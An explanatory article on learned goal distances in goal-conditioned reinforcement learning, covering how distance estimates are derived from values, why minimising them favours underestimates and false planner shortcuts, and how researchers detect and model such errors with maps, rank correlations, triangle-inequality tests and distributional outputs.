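# Pessimism and uncertainty estimates for learned goal distances

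## What a learned goal distance is and what it is used for

A learned goal distance is a neural network's estimate of how many steps an agent needs to get from one state to another. It is used in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which one agent, such as a simulated robot, learns from experience to reach whichever goal a user picks. The number of steps can differ greatly from the physical distance, since two points on either side of a maze wall may be a metre apart but hundreds of steps from each other. Some of the network's estimates are wrong, and an agent that always follows the smallest estimate will end up following some that are too low. Researchers guard against this mostly by estimating how uncertain the network is or by deliberately increasing the distance estimates that are in doubt.

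A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position, joint angles and speeds of a four-legged robot in a maze. A goal is a state to reach, or in some papers only part of one, such as the position. A policy is a rule that maps the current state and goal to an action, and a trajectory is the record of one run. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Often a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The goal-conditioned value V is the expected return from a given state for a given goal. The temporal distance, or goal distance, d is the expected number of steps from the state to the goal.

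### From values to distances

Most learned distances are computed from values, because standard algorithms already produce those. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, with no discount, a goal 12 steps away has a value of −12. In general, V = −d, where d is the distance in steps. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) takes this convention from Kaelbling (1993). Under it, a goal that the agent can never reach has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output.

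The other common convention gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, so V = γ^d, and taking logarithms gives d = log V / log γ. With γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has a value of 0.99^100, or 0.366, and log 0.366 / log 0.99 recovers the 100. Unreachable goals have a harmless value of zero, but the values of distant goals are close together near zero. If the network's value is too high by 0.01, a true distance of 100 comes out as 97, and a true distance of 500 comes out as 408.

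Many current methods mix the conventions by discounting the −1 per step. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting value as V = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), so d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ. With γ = 0.99, the goal 100 steps away has a value of −63.4, and no value can fall below −100. Papers also don't always state distances in steps. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) multiplies the step count by −log γ, so with γ = 0.999 a goal 1,000 steps away is at a distance of almost exactly 1.

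The discounted formulas are exact only when the number of steps is fixed. If an agent reaches a goal in 10 steps half the time and in 190 steps the other half, the average is 100 steps. But with γ = 0.99, the average of γ^d is 0.526, which the formula converts to 64 steps. Discounting gives more weight to quick arrivals, so even a perfectly trained value can yield a distance shorter than the true average.

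### Whose distance?

"The expected number of steps" can mean the number under the best possible policy or under the policy that collected the data, which may have taken indirect routes. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) matches each meaning to a family of algorithms.

Researchers usually estimate the best policy's distance by bootstrapping, which means training the network towards a target that contains its own estimate. The target is zero at the goal. At any other state, it is one step plus the estimated distance from the next state, assuming the best action there. Repeating this over many transitions passes information backwards from the goal. Bootstrapping can also combine trajectories, which is called stitching. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, bootstrapping can produce a distance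 from A to C even though no trajectory covered the whole route. However, an error at B feeds into the estimate at A, and such errors compound over long routes.

A network can learn the data-collecting policy's distance from counted steps. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) pick two states from the same trajectory, at times i and j, and train the network to predict j − i. Errors don't compound, because every target is a real count. But the counts tend to be too low, for two reasons. Recordings have a finite length, so they miss the slowest journeys, and a pair of states enters the training set only if the agent got from the first to the second. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate the second problem with two routes. One takes two steps but succeeds only with probability p and otherwise ends in a trap,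 while the other takes three steps and always succeeds. The risky route has a distance of 2 whatever p is, so an agent that minimises distance takes it even when p is 0.05.

It is not settled which error does more harm. Myers and colleagues point out in the same 2025 paper that methods built on the recorded policy's behaviour often outperform bootstrapped ones, even though, strictly speaking, they estimate the wrong quantity.

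Either way, the learner needs examples of reached goals, and most early attempts miss their goal. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* by relabelling failed runs. They store each run's transitions again, replacing the intended goal with a state the agent did reach. This is valid because the goal affects the agent's choice of actions but not how the environment responds to them.

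The best policy's distances also form a quasimetric. A quasimetric is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z takes no more than going from x to y and then from y to z. Unlike an ordinary metric, it may differ by direction, as when a hill takes longer to climb than to descend. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that minus the optimal goal-conditioned value is always a quasimetric, but minus the value of an arbitrary policy may not be. For example, a poor policy might take 3 steps from A to B and 3 from B to C, but 20 when its goal is to go from A to C. Because optimal distances obey the triangle inequality, several methods use networks whose architecture guarantees it.

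### The standard testbed

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark, *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 85 datasets across eight types of simulated environment, including mazes, robot-arm manipulation and a drawing task. The setting is offline, meaning the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out during training. Each task has five pairs of start and goal, and the score is the average percentage of runs that reach the goal. The mazes vary in size and in the body to be steered, which ranges from a simple point to a humanoid whose longest routes take about 3,000 steps.

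Each maze has different kinds of recordings. In the "navigate" datasets, a noisy expert travels to one random goal after another, which produces long, coherent trajectories. In the "stitch" datasets, no trajectory covers more than four maze cells, so the agent must join as many as eight of them to finish a task. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) reports that start and goal in the giant maze can be up to 30 apart. The "explore" datasets contain random, low-skill movement that covers much of the maze. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses all three kinds.

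Park and colleagues' benchmark results show the difference between the two distances. When steering a point through the large maze, quasimetric learning, which aims at the best policy's distance, succeeded in 86% of runs with navigate data and 84% with stitch data. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which estimates the data-collecting policy's value, succeeded in 39% with navigate data and none with stitch data. With a four-legged "ant" in a maze of the same size, the contrast mostly disappears. Going from navigate to stitch data, the quasimetric method fell from 75% to 18% and the contrastive one from 83% to 11%. So learning the best policy's distance is not enough to make stitching work when the body is hard to control.

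### What the distance is for

The most direct use is choosing actions. If the network also takes the first action as an input, the agent can compare the available actions and take the one with the smallest remaining distance. When actions are continuous, as with joint torques, researchers train a second network to output an action that minimizes this distance.

A planner can also use the distances to weight the edges of a graph. In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the nodes are states that the agent has visited, and each edge is weighted by the predicted number of steps between two of them. The method drops edges above a cutoff and runs Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find a chain of waypoints. The waypoints help because learned policies tend to reach nearby goals reliably but often fail to reach distant ones. In simple two-dimensional mazes, the same policy that failed on distant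 goals reached goals more than 100 steps away once the graph supplied waypoints. Opryshko and colleagues apply the idea to pretrained policies, taking the distances from the existing value network.

The last use is as a reward for training a policy, which can be done in two ways. Hartikainen and colleagues set the reward at each step to the negative of the agent's current distance to the goal. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) does the same, with distances that a network learns from imagined runs inside a model of the environment. In *TLDR*, Bae, Park and Lee (2024) instead reward the agent for the reduction in distance at each step. If an agent starts 10 steps from the goal and walks straight there, the first method gives it a total reward of −(10 + 9 + … + 1) = −55, and any detour lowers that total. The second method gives it a total of 10 however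 long it takes to reach the goal, so only discounting makes the quick route better.

The kind of distance used in the reward also matters. Bae and colleagues argue that using the current policy's expected distance would reward the agent for imitating a mediocre policy, so they use an estimate of the shortest distance instead. In their tests on an ant robot, in the open and in a large maze, the agent covered more of the environment with this reward than with one based on expected distances.

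Bohlinger and Peters train a goal distance but use it only to shape the network's internal representation, not to choose actions directly, and they predict the value separately. They do so because, much as in the two-route example, two actions that reach the goal after the same number of steps have the same target distance, even if one of them fails most of the time.

### Which way is cautious, and about what?

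A longer distance means a lower value, so overestimating the value underestimates the distance. Suppose a goal is truly 200 steps away. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, its value should be 0.134. If a network outputs 0.30 instead, the implied distance is 120 steps, which is optimistic. The general literature on reinforcement learning describes pessimism as lowering values, which for goal distances means raising the number of steps. Where a value-based method takes the lowest of several estimates, its distance-based equivalent takes the highest.

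How much to lengthen a distance estimate depends on why it is uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. It arises easily in Eysenbach and colleagues' planner. A store of 1,000 visited states contains a million ordered pairs, and the planner may need the distance for any of them, including many whose states never occurred together in training. If no recorded run connects two rooms, the network's estimate of the distance between them is an extrapolation, and a few recorded walks between the rooms would resolve the uncertainty.

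Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, so it remains however much data there is. OGBench includes a maze designed to test this, where black holes send the agent to one of three white holes at random, one of which is a dead end. More recordings would give a better estimate of the odds, but the next jump would be just as unpredictable. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the number of steps between two states in such settings as a random variable, and replaces the step count with a distance built from the discounted probability of being at the goal.

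Ignoring randomness in the outcomes of actions, or mistaking it for uncertainty from missing data, can greatly reduce a method's success rate. Quasimetric learning, in the form Wang and colleagues derived, assumes that each action has one fixed result, so it treats a lucky jump as a dependable short route. In Park and colleagues' results with the point agent and navigate data, its success rate was 86% in the ordinary large maze and 4% in the teleport maze of the same size. A simpler bootstrapped method, goal-conditioned implicit value learning, scored 45% in both. More data of the same kind would not have helped the quasimetric method much, because its assumption causes the optimism. Missing data cause a different problem, the false shortcuts that a planner finds between unconnected rooms.

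## How distances that are too short get exploited, and how to find them

Learned distances can be right on average and still mislead an agent that looks for the smallest one. Suppose an agent compares 100 candidate waypoints that are all truly 20 steps away, and the network's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 4 steps. Most of the estimates lie between 16 and 24, but the lowest, which the agent acts on, averages about 10.

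This number follows from the statistics of sorted samples. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the exact formula for the average value at each rank, and *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the average gap between the lowest and highest of 100 standard normal draws. By symmetry, the lowest draw averages half that gap below the mean, or 2.51 standard deviations, so the lowest estimate averages 20 − 4 × 2.51, or about 10. With ten candidates it averages 13.8, and with two it averages 17.7. Searching more candidates therefore finds worse errors, even with the same network.

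The size of the effect depends on the errors being independent, but real networks tend to make similar errors at neighbouring states. An error shared by all candidates does not change which one has the lowest estimate. If half the variance were common to all 100, the lowest estimate would average 12.9. Some optimism remains even without independence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves this for m equally good actions whose value errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest value is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), so the lowest distance is too short by at least as much. For 100 candidates and C = 16, this minimum is only 0.4 steps, reached in the unusual case where 99 estimates are 0.4 steps too short and one is about 40 steps too long.

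Overestimation shrinks with more data but grows with the number of actions. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the overestimation of Q-learning, the standard bootstrapping algorithm, in a simple problem with k actions. After n episodes, the overestimation is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ measures the noise in the outcomes.

### How one wrong pair misleads its neighbours

Bootstrapping selects estimates in the same way during training. Each target uses the smallest estimate among the next states, so it tends to pick one that is too short. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) attributes Q-learning's systematic overestimation to this step. The classic remedy uses one value function to pick the action and another to evaluate it, but the version most used with neural networks removes only part of the bias.

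Many offline methods replace the explicit minimum with expectile regression, which fits an average weighted toward better outcomes. If half the recorded next steps give a target distance of 10 steps and half give 30, weighting the shorter target nine to one gives 12. That is close to the best policy's distance if the 10 is correct, but far too short if the 10 is an error. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) attributes the inflated values that such methods give to unconnected pairs to this built-in optimism.

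*Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows the damage with three states and a goal g. The recordings contain transitions from s1 to s2, from s2 to g, and from s1 to s3. Nothing in them leads from s3 to g, so the pair (s3, g) is unconnected. The reward is −1 per step with no discount, and the value of (s3, g) happens to start at 0, which means a distance of zero.

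The correct values are −1 at s2 and −2 at s1. But when training compares the two actions at s1, going to s2 is worth −1 + (−1) = −2, while going to s3 is worth −1 + 0 = −1. Training uses the higher value, so it treats s1 as one step from the goal instead of two, and the policy goes to s3. More training on the same recordings doesn't help, because they contain no path from s3 to g that could correct the value of (s3, g). In a real network this value would not stay at exactly 0, since the same weights serve every pair and training on other pairs shifts it, but nothing in the data pulls it towards the correct value.

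Ke and colleagues also bound how far such errors can travel. Let ζ_k(s, g) be the gap between the learned value and the optimal one after k rounds of training, and let δ_k(s, g) be the gap between the learned value and the exact target for that round. Then

ζ_k(s, g) ≤ δ_k(s, g) + γ · max ζ_{k−1}(s′, g),

where the maximum runs over the states s′ that can follow s. In words, the error at a state is at most the fitting error of the current round plus γ times the largest error among the next states in the round before. The proof adds and subtracts the exact target, then uses the fact that two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between their entries.

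Applying the bound repeatedly shows how errors build up over a long route. With perfect fitting and γ = 0.99, an error at one state can reach a state 100 steps earlier at 37% of its original size. If each round adds a fitting error of up to ε, the total error can grow to ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε.

This bound is a worst case and is often loose. With γ = 0.99, the true value of an unreachable goal is −100, so a value of 0 at s3 is wrong by 100. The bound then allows an error of 99 at s1, but the actual error there is 0.99. The bound is also the same for errors in either direction, although only optimistic errors do harm in the example. If the network had overestimated the distance from s3 to the goal, the policy would have correctly gone to s2.

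Leaving unconnected pairs out of training would avoid the problem, but stitching requires goals from other trajectories, and researchers usually draw these at random from the whole dataset. Ke and colleagues tested goal-conditioned implicit value learning with different shares of random goals, on the task of steering a point through the large maze. With navigate data, where start and goal lie on the same trajectory, the method did best with no random goals. With stitch data, it failed at every share tested. Ke and colleagues' own method penalises the values of random pairs during training.

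Connected and unconnected pairs are also hard to tell apart. Ke and colleagues call a pair connected if a chain of recorded transitions links the state to the goal, each starting exactly where the last one ended. In a maze with continuous positions, two separate trajectories almost never share an exact state, so stitching depends on the network treating nearby states as the same. This also produces false shortcuts when a wall separates two nearby states.

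Lucky outcomes can make the distances of connected pairs too short as well. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this optimism spreads to other states during training, as it does from s3.

### What an agent does with a false shortcut

A planner that searches a graph is especially vulnerable to distances that are too short, because it compares every route through every edge. Eysenbach and colleagues call the false shortcuts "wormholes", since the resulting plan would work only if the agent could teleport. A single wormhole can spoil many plans, because any route through it looks shorter than the routes the agent can actually follow. For example, the agent heads for a waypoint behind a wall and gets stuck at the wall. If it replans there, the route through the same edge still looks shortest.

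Dropping long edges is only a partial defence, because the planner has only predicted lengths to filter on. Suppose a million pairs of states were all truly 20 steps apart, with the same errors as in the opening example. A cutoff of 3 steps would let through about 11 false edges, and a cutoff of 8 steps about 1,350. Eysenbach and colleagues found their planner sensitive to the cutoff. If it was too low, the search found no path to the goal, and raising it made underestimated edges more likely.

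Opryshko and colleagues showed how much harm such edges can do. They linked each of 4,000 recorded states to its k nearest neighbours by straight-line distance, which ignores walls, and used the graph to guide a humanoid through the giant maze. With k = 5, the graph had no path from start to goal in 64% of runs, and 28% of runs succeeded. With k = 10, a path always existed and success rose to 59%. Success then fell to 19% with k = 20 and to 3% with k = 50, which was no better than the same policy without a planner. Raising k only adds edges, so the added edges caused the drop.

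Planners also tend to choose routes that depend on a lucky jump. Bae, Hwang and colleagues illustrate this in OGBench's teleport maze, where a planner using an ordinary graph favours a waypoint beside the teleporter because it is close, even though the teleporter may send the agent to a dead end.

When the distance serves as a reward, the effect of an underestimate depends on the form of the reward. Suppose an agent starts 50 steps from its goal in an episode of 200 steps, and the network wrongly places a corner 5 steps from the agent at a distance of 2 from the goal. If the reward at each step is minus the current distance, walking straight to the goal gives a total of −(50 + 49 + … + 1) = −1,275. Going to the corner gives about −250 on the way and then −2 per step for the remaining 195 steps, for a total of about −640. The agent does better by standing in the corner because the false estimate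 raises its reward at every step it stays there. The goal would become the better choice only in episodes longer than about 517 steps.

An agent rewarded for progress receives 48 when it enters the corner and the estimate drops from 50 to 2. It receives nothing for staying and loses the 48 if it leaves. Walking to the goal yields 50, so without discounting the goal is slightly better. With γ = 0.99, the corner is worth about 46, because its reward comes early, and the walk is worth only 39.5. *ProgAgent* (2026), a robot-learning method, uses learned progress as a "potential function", a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. That guarantee applies when the bonus is added to a true reward for the task, so it doesn't protect an agent with no other reward.

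The penalty for leaving matters too. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm that must avoid pillars receives a reward for each reduction in distance but no penalty for increases, so that it can make detours. That distance is measured physically, but with a learned distance, the same term would let an agent step in and out of the false corner and collect 48 each time. The arm's full reward also subtracts the distance at every step, which penalizes loitering as long as the distance is correct.

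Work on robot arms shows that this kind of exploitation can be hard to notice. *CriticHack* (2026) studies learned rewards that score camera images against an instruction. Fine-tuning a policy on one of these rewards raised its success rate at opening a drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. Most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, but attempts on the wrong object looked like progress and scored much higher, so training made them more common. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Dream2Reward* that a reward for progress along a demonstrated task can stay high after a wrong move. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent isn't exploiting errors in its reward.

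### Mapping the distances to one goal

The quickest check is to fix one goal, compute the predicted distance to it from every position in the maze, and colour the floor plan by that distance. A false shortcut appears as a patch of low distance on the other side of a wall from the goal.

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the learned values for an ant in the large maze with stitch data. Goal-conditioned implicit value learning with an ordinary network gave high values to places that were near the goal in a straight line but separated from it by walls. Quasimetric learning did not make this error. To find out why, they swapped the architectures. The quasimetric network reduced the error in implicit value learning, while quasimetric learning with an ordinary network became unstable. They conclude that the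 architecture, rather than the training objective, prevents the error. On robot-arm tasks, however, the quasimetric network tended to lower success.

A clean map for one dataset is weak evidence that the map for another will be clean. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maps the same kind of maze with explore data instead, and quasimetric learning produced many visual artefacts there. Another bootstrapped method, goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning, gave low distances only in a small region around the goal. Ke and colleagues found something similar for a point in the giant maze, where implicit value learning gave all distant states values around −200, and a corner relatively near the goal looked much like the one farthest from it. Such a flat map has no obvious shortcut, but it gives the agent almost nothing to follow, so small errors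 determine which way it goes.

Maps cover only a small part of what the network has learned. Each map shows a single goal, so a planner with 1,000 waypoints would need 1,000 maps. Usually only position varies within a map, although an ant's distance to the goal also depends on its joints and speed.

### Comparing with true shortest paths

In simulated mazes, researchers can compute the correct distances. They divide the maze into cells, run a shortest-path algorithm over them, and check whether the predicted distances rank pairs of locations in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

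*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) computes it separately for each quarter of the distance range, so that good results at long range cannot hide errors at short range. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* also groups pairs by distance, but tests whether the learned values rank intermediate goals by how much closer they bring the agent.

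The correlation seems to track performance. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) compares learned similarities between states with shortest maze paths. Correlations of 0.27, 0.32, 0.53 and 0.66 corresponded to average success rates of 26%, 31%, 36% and 39%. These are only four data points, and the paper notes that the shortest path ignores the robot's dynamics. For example, an ant robot may need far longer to turn around than to walk the same distance ahead.

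Bohlinger and Peters avoid that problem by comparing the learned distance with the number of steps their trained ant still needed to reach the goal. The rank correlation was 0.93 in their hardest maze. A network that had learned only straight-line distance might also score well in some layouts, so they removed the effect of straight-line distance in a second maze, where the goal was in a dead end. The correlation was still 0.62. However, a run that never reaches the goal has no remaining step count, so this comparison can miss the states where a false shortcut traps the agent.

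A high correlation can also hide many false shortcuts. If a network ranked a million pairs perfectly, except that it placed the 10,000 farthest pairs among the nearest, its rank correlation would still be 0.94, but a planner would find 10,000 false edges. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) adds a measure of how much the ratio between predicted and true distance varies, which is more informative about uneven errors but still summarizes all pairs. A more useful measure for a planner is how many of the pairs predicted to be near are really within reach.

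### Testing whether near predictions mean success

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in 2019 by running the policy. Their agent moved north, south, east or west through simulated 3D houses. It saw only an image of the goal and a panorama stitched from four small colour or depth images. Training episodes ended when the agent came within 1 metre of the goal or after 20 steps. In 80% of these episodes, the goal was within 4 steps. For planning, the agent used 1,000 stored observations, three value networks and a cutoff of 3 steps.

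They then tested goals 2 to 20 steps away, with 30 pairs of start and goal at each distance and five separately trained agents. A run succeeded if the agent came within 1 metre of the goal in 100 steps. As the distance grew, their method, usually known as SoRB, kept succeeding about 90% of the time, while the success rates of all the earlier methods fell quickly. Most of the experiments used one house, chosen because it had several rooms on one floor, and a second house gave nearly identical results.

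The second-best method was Semi-Parametric Topological Memory (SPTM), from 2018, which also searches a graph. It predicts whether one state is reachable from another rather than how many steps lie between them, and it trains its policy with supervised learning. To test whether the policy or the distances made the difference, Eysenbach and colleagues put SPTM's policy into their own planner. The planner's success rate stayed the same, which suggested that the distances made the difference.

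Eysenbach and colleagues compared SoRB's and SPTM's distances with a precision-recall curve. For any cutoff on the predictions, precision is the share of accepted pairs for which the policy reaches the goal, and recall is the share of all reachable pairs that the cutoff accepts. If a cutoff accepts 100 pairs, the policy succeeds on 80 of them, and 160 pairs are reachable overall, precision is 80% and recall is 50%. Moving the cutoff traces the curve, and a larger area under it means the predictions order the pairs better. Because only the ordering matters, SoRB's step counts can be compared with SPTM's probabilities. SoRB's area was 22% larger on average. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to SPTM learning its distances from a random policy, although a different policy has to follow the edges.

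The result is relative, so it doesn't show how many false shortcuts SoRB still had. The test also requires running the agent, which is not always possible in offline work. And a failed run may mean the policy is weak rather than the goal is far away. Both are equally bad for a planner, because it needs edges that its policy can travel.

### Testing the triangle inequality

The last check needs no map of the maze and no new runs. If the predicted distance from a to c is greater than the sum of the predicted distances from a to b and from b to c, at least one of the three predictions differs from the true distance under the best policy.

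Opryshko and colleagues tested three learning methods in the giant maze, using stitch data for the ant and the humanoid. For each, they sampled a million random triplets of states, plus a million in which all three predicted distances fell below their threshold for trusted hops. Among these nearby states, when the distances violated the triangle inequality, they did so by an average of 0.002 to 3.1 steps, depending on the method and the body. Among the random triplets, the average violation was 575 to 588 steps for the two methods based on implicit Q-learning. For quasimetric learning, it was close to zero in both samples, as its architecture suggests.

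The implicit methods violated the triangle inequality more often at short range. With the hierarchical version on the humanoid, 13.4% of near triplets violated it, compared with 0.2% of all triplets. But an error of 3 steps rarely ruins a plan. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that short predicted distances are consistent enough to plan with, so their planner relies on short hops.

The violations of hundreds of steps may arise because the direct distance from a to c is far too long, rather than because one of the two legs is too short and creates a false shortcut. Both implicit methods use a discounted penalty of −1 per step, and converting their values to steps greatly magnifies errors near the lowest possible value. With γ = 0.99, a value of −99 converts to 458 steps and a value of −99.9 to 687.

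A false shortcut can also pass the test. In Ke and colleagues' example, the learned distance is 1 from s1 to s3, 0 from s3 to the goal and 1 from s1 to the goal. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality exactly because bootstrapping has adjusted the estimate at s1 to fit the error at s3. A method can also fail even when its distances are consistent. In Opryshko and colleagues' tests, quasimetric learning without their planner reached the goal in 2% of runs with the ant and 0.5% with the humanoid, in the same mazes where its distances had almost no violations.

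## Predicting a distribution over distances instead of one number

A network that outputs a single distance predicts 20 steps both for a goal that always takes 20 steps and for one that takes 10 steps half the time and 30 the other half. Some methods therefore have the network output a probability for each possible number of steps. This distribution distinguishes the two cases and can also represent a goal that the agent may never reach.

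### One bin per step

Eysenbach and colleagues predicted a distribution over distances mainly because unreachable goals have infinite distance. Clipping an ordinary network's output to a fixed range would avoid infinite values, but they found clipped networks hard to train. They instead used distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts probabilities for a set of possible returns rather than their average.

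The network has one output, or bin, for each number of steps, and the probabilities in the bins sum to 1. The last bin covers its own distance and anything farther. The training target for a state is the next state's distribution moved one bin outward, because reaching the next state takes one step. Probability that would move past the last bin stays in it. At the goal, the target puts all the probability in the bin for zero steps.

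Suppose there are five bins, for 0, 1, 2, 3 and at least 4 steps, and the next state has the probabilities (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The target for the current state is then (0, 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The final 0.2 combines the 0.1 that moves up from the 3-step bin with the 0.1 that was already in the last bin. If the last bin counts as 4 steps, the expected distance rises from 1.8 to 2.7. The increase is 0.9 instead of a full step because the 0.1 already in the last bin stays there.

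This cap lets training converge when a goal is unreachable. If the goal is outside a closed room, and the network starts with a probability of 0.2 in each of five bins for every state in the room, one round of updates gives (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) and the next gives (0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6). After four rounds, all the probability is in the last bin, and further updates don't change it. A single undiscounted distance estimate would keep growing by one step per round.

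However, the updates need recorded transitions, and in the three-state example from Ke and colleagues, none leaves s3. If the network initially puts all the probability for s3 and the goal in the zero-step bin, no update moves that probability, and the false shortcut remains.

In the house experiments, training episodes stop after 20 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues treat only arrival as an ending when they update the distance estimates. If the update also treated the cutoff as an ending, it would stop counting steps there, and states far from the goal would look close to it.

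When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the distributional output, their planner did worse than a random policy. This is strong evidence that the bins help but weak evidence that the spread is useful, because the bins also keep the values in a fixed range and the planner reduces each distribution to its mean before it searches. They also tried a more cautious estimate. For each number of steps, they took the lowest probability of having arrived by then that any of several networks gave, and they used the mean of the resulting distribution. This estimate worked poorly.

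### Mean, quantile or deadline

An agent can use a distribution over distances to choose a route in several ways. Suppose a corridor always takes 12 steps, while a doorway takes 8 steps 85% of the time and 30 steps otherwise. The doorway's mean is 11.3 steps, so an agent that minimizes the mean takes the doorway. The 90% quantile is the smallest number of steps within which the agent arrives at least 90% of the time. It is 12 for the corridor and 30 for the doorway, so an agent that minimizes this quantile takes the corridor.

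| Route | Mean | 80% quantile | 90% quantile | Arrival within 10 steps | Arrival within 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0% | 100% |
| Doorway | 11.3 | 8 | 30 | 85% | 85% |

The doorway has the lower mean distance, and the corridor has the lower 90% quantile. An upper quantile reflects slow outcomes only if they are likely enough. The doorway has the lower 80% quantile, and it still would if the slow passage took 300 steps instead of 30, although its mean would then rise to 51.8. If the agent has a deadline, either route can be the better choice, depending on how much time it has.

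Quantiles are also awkward for planners, because Dijkstra's algorithm adds up edge lengths and quantiles, unlike means, don't add up correctly along a route. Suppose a route has ten independent hops, each of which takes 2 steps 85% of the time and 10 steps otherwise. The 90% quantile of each hop is 10, so the planner would give the route a length of 100. The true 90% quantile of the whole route is 44, because the hops are very unlikely to all take 10 steps. Splitting the same route into more hops can therefore increase its estimated length.

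A deadline should also affect how the agent acts, which a distribution learned for one fixed policy can't capture. *C-Learning* (Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem et al., 2020) trains a network to predict the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal within h steps. This probability is 1 at the goal, and 0 anywhere else if no steps remain. Otherwise, it is the average probability over the states the action could lead to, with h − 1 steps left and assuming the best action afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest probability and then reduces h by one.

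They illustrate the effect on a slippery 7-by-5 grid with two holes, where the agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. The trained agent took the direct path and risked falling into a hole when the deadline was 6 steps, but went around the holes when it was 24.

If the user has no deadline in mind, Naderian and colleagues choose the shortest one for which the probability of reaching the goal is at least a fraction α of the best achievable. For example, if the agent can arrive with probability 0.6 within 6 steps, 0.9 within 12 and 0.95 within 24, then α = 0.9 requires a probability of at least 0.855 and selects 12 steps. A higher α can select a longer deadline in exchange for a better chance of arriving. Because the threshold is relative, the rule still selects a deadline when the best achievable probability is only 0.05, so it doesn't identify goals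 the agent should refuse.

Deadlines can also make learning easier. Suppose the best action leads to the goal in 5 steps and another takes 7. With γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 0.951 and 0.932, so errors of about 0.01 can reverse their order. Their probabilities of arriving within 5 steps are 1 and 0, a much wider gap. In a simulated car with limited steering, the method reached 86% of goals, against 51% for ordinary Q-learning with relabelled goals. The car's movements are deterministic, so avoiding risky outcomes can't explain that gain.

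### Distributions that assume arrival

A network can also learn a distribution from counted steps, without bootstrapping. *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data* (Hejna, Gao and Sadigh, 2023) models the distribution of step counts between states in recorded data. Predicting a distribution does not by itself stop counted steps from being too low.

*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) shows that minimising a single learned distance can select an action that is unlikely to reach the goal. With enough data, fitting a single distance to counted steps is equivalent to learning a distribution over those counts and taking its mean. That distribution sums to 1 over the observed counts, so it describes when the agent arrives, given that it arrives. Suppose one action reaches the goal after one step with probability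 0.01 and otherwise never does. Another action reaches it after one step with certainty, and the agent then stays there. The unreliable action has a distance of 1, because every recorded arrival took one step. The reliable action has a larger average distance, because the agent is also at the goal after two steps, three steps and so on, so minimising the distance selects the unreliable action, which is 100 times less likely to succeed.

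The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. In Akella's version of the two-route example, the risky route takes one step and the safe route takes two. If the risky route works 10% of the time, γ = 0.99 and the reward is −1 per step, the risky route has a value of −90.1 and the safe route has a value of −1.99. The difference grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Counted distances can also violate the triangle inequality even when the network fits them perfectly. In another of Akella's examples, the distance from state 1 to state 2 is 1, and so is the distance from state 2 to state 6. But the average recorded journey from state 1 to state 6 is longer than two steps, because many successful journeys take a longer route. A failed triangle test may therefore come from the kind of distance being learned rather than a badly trained network.

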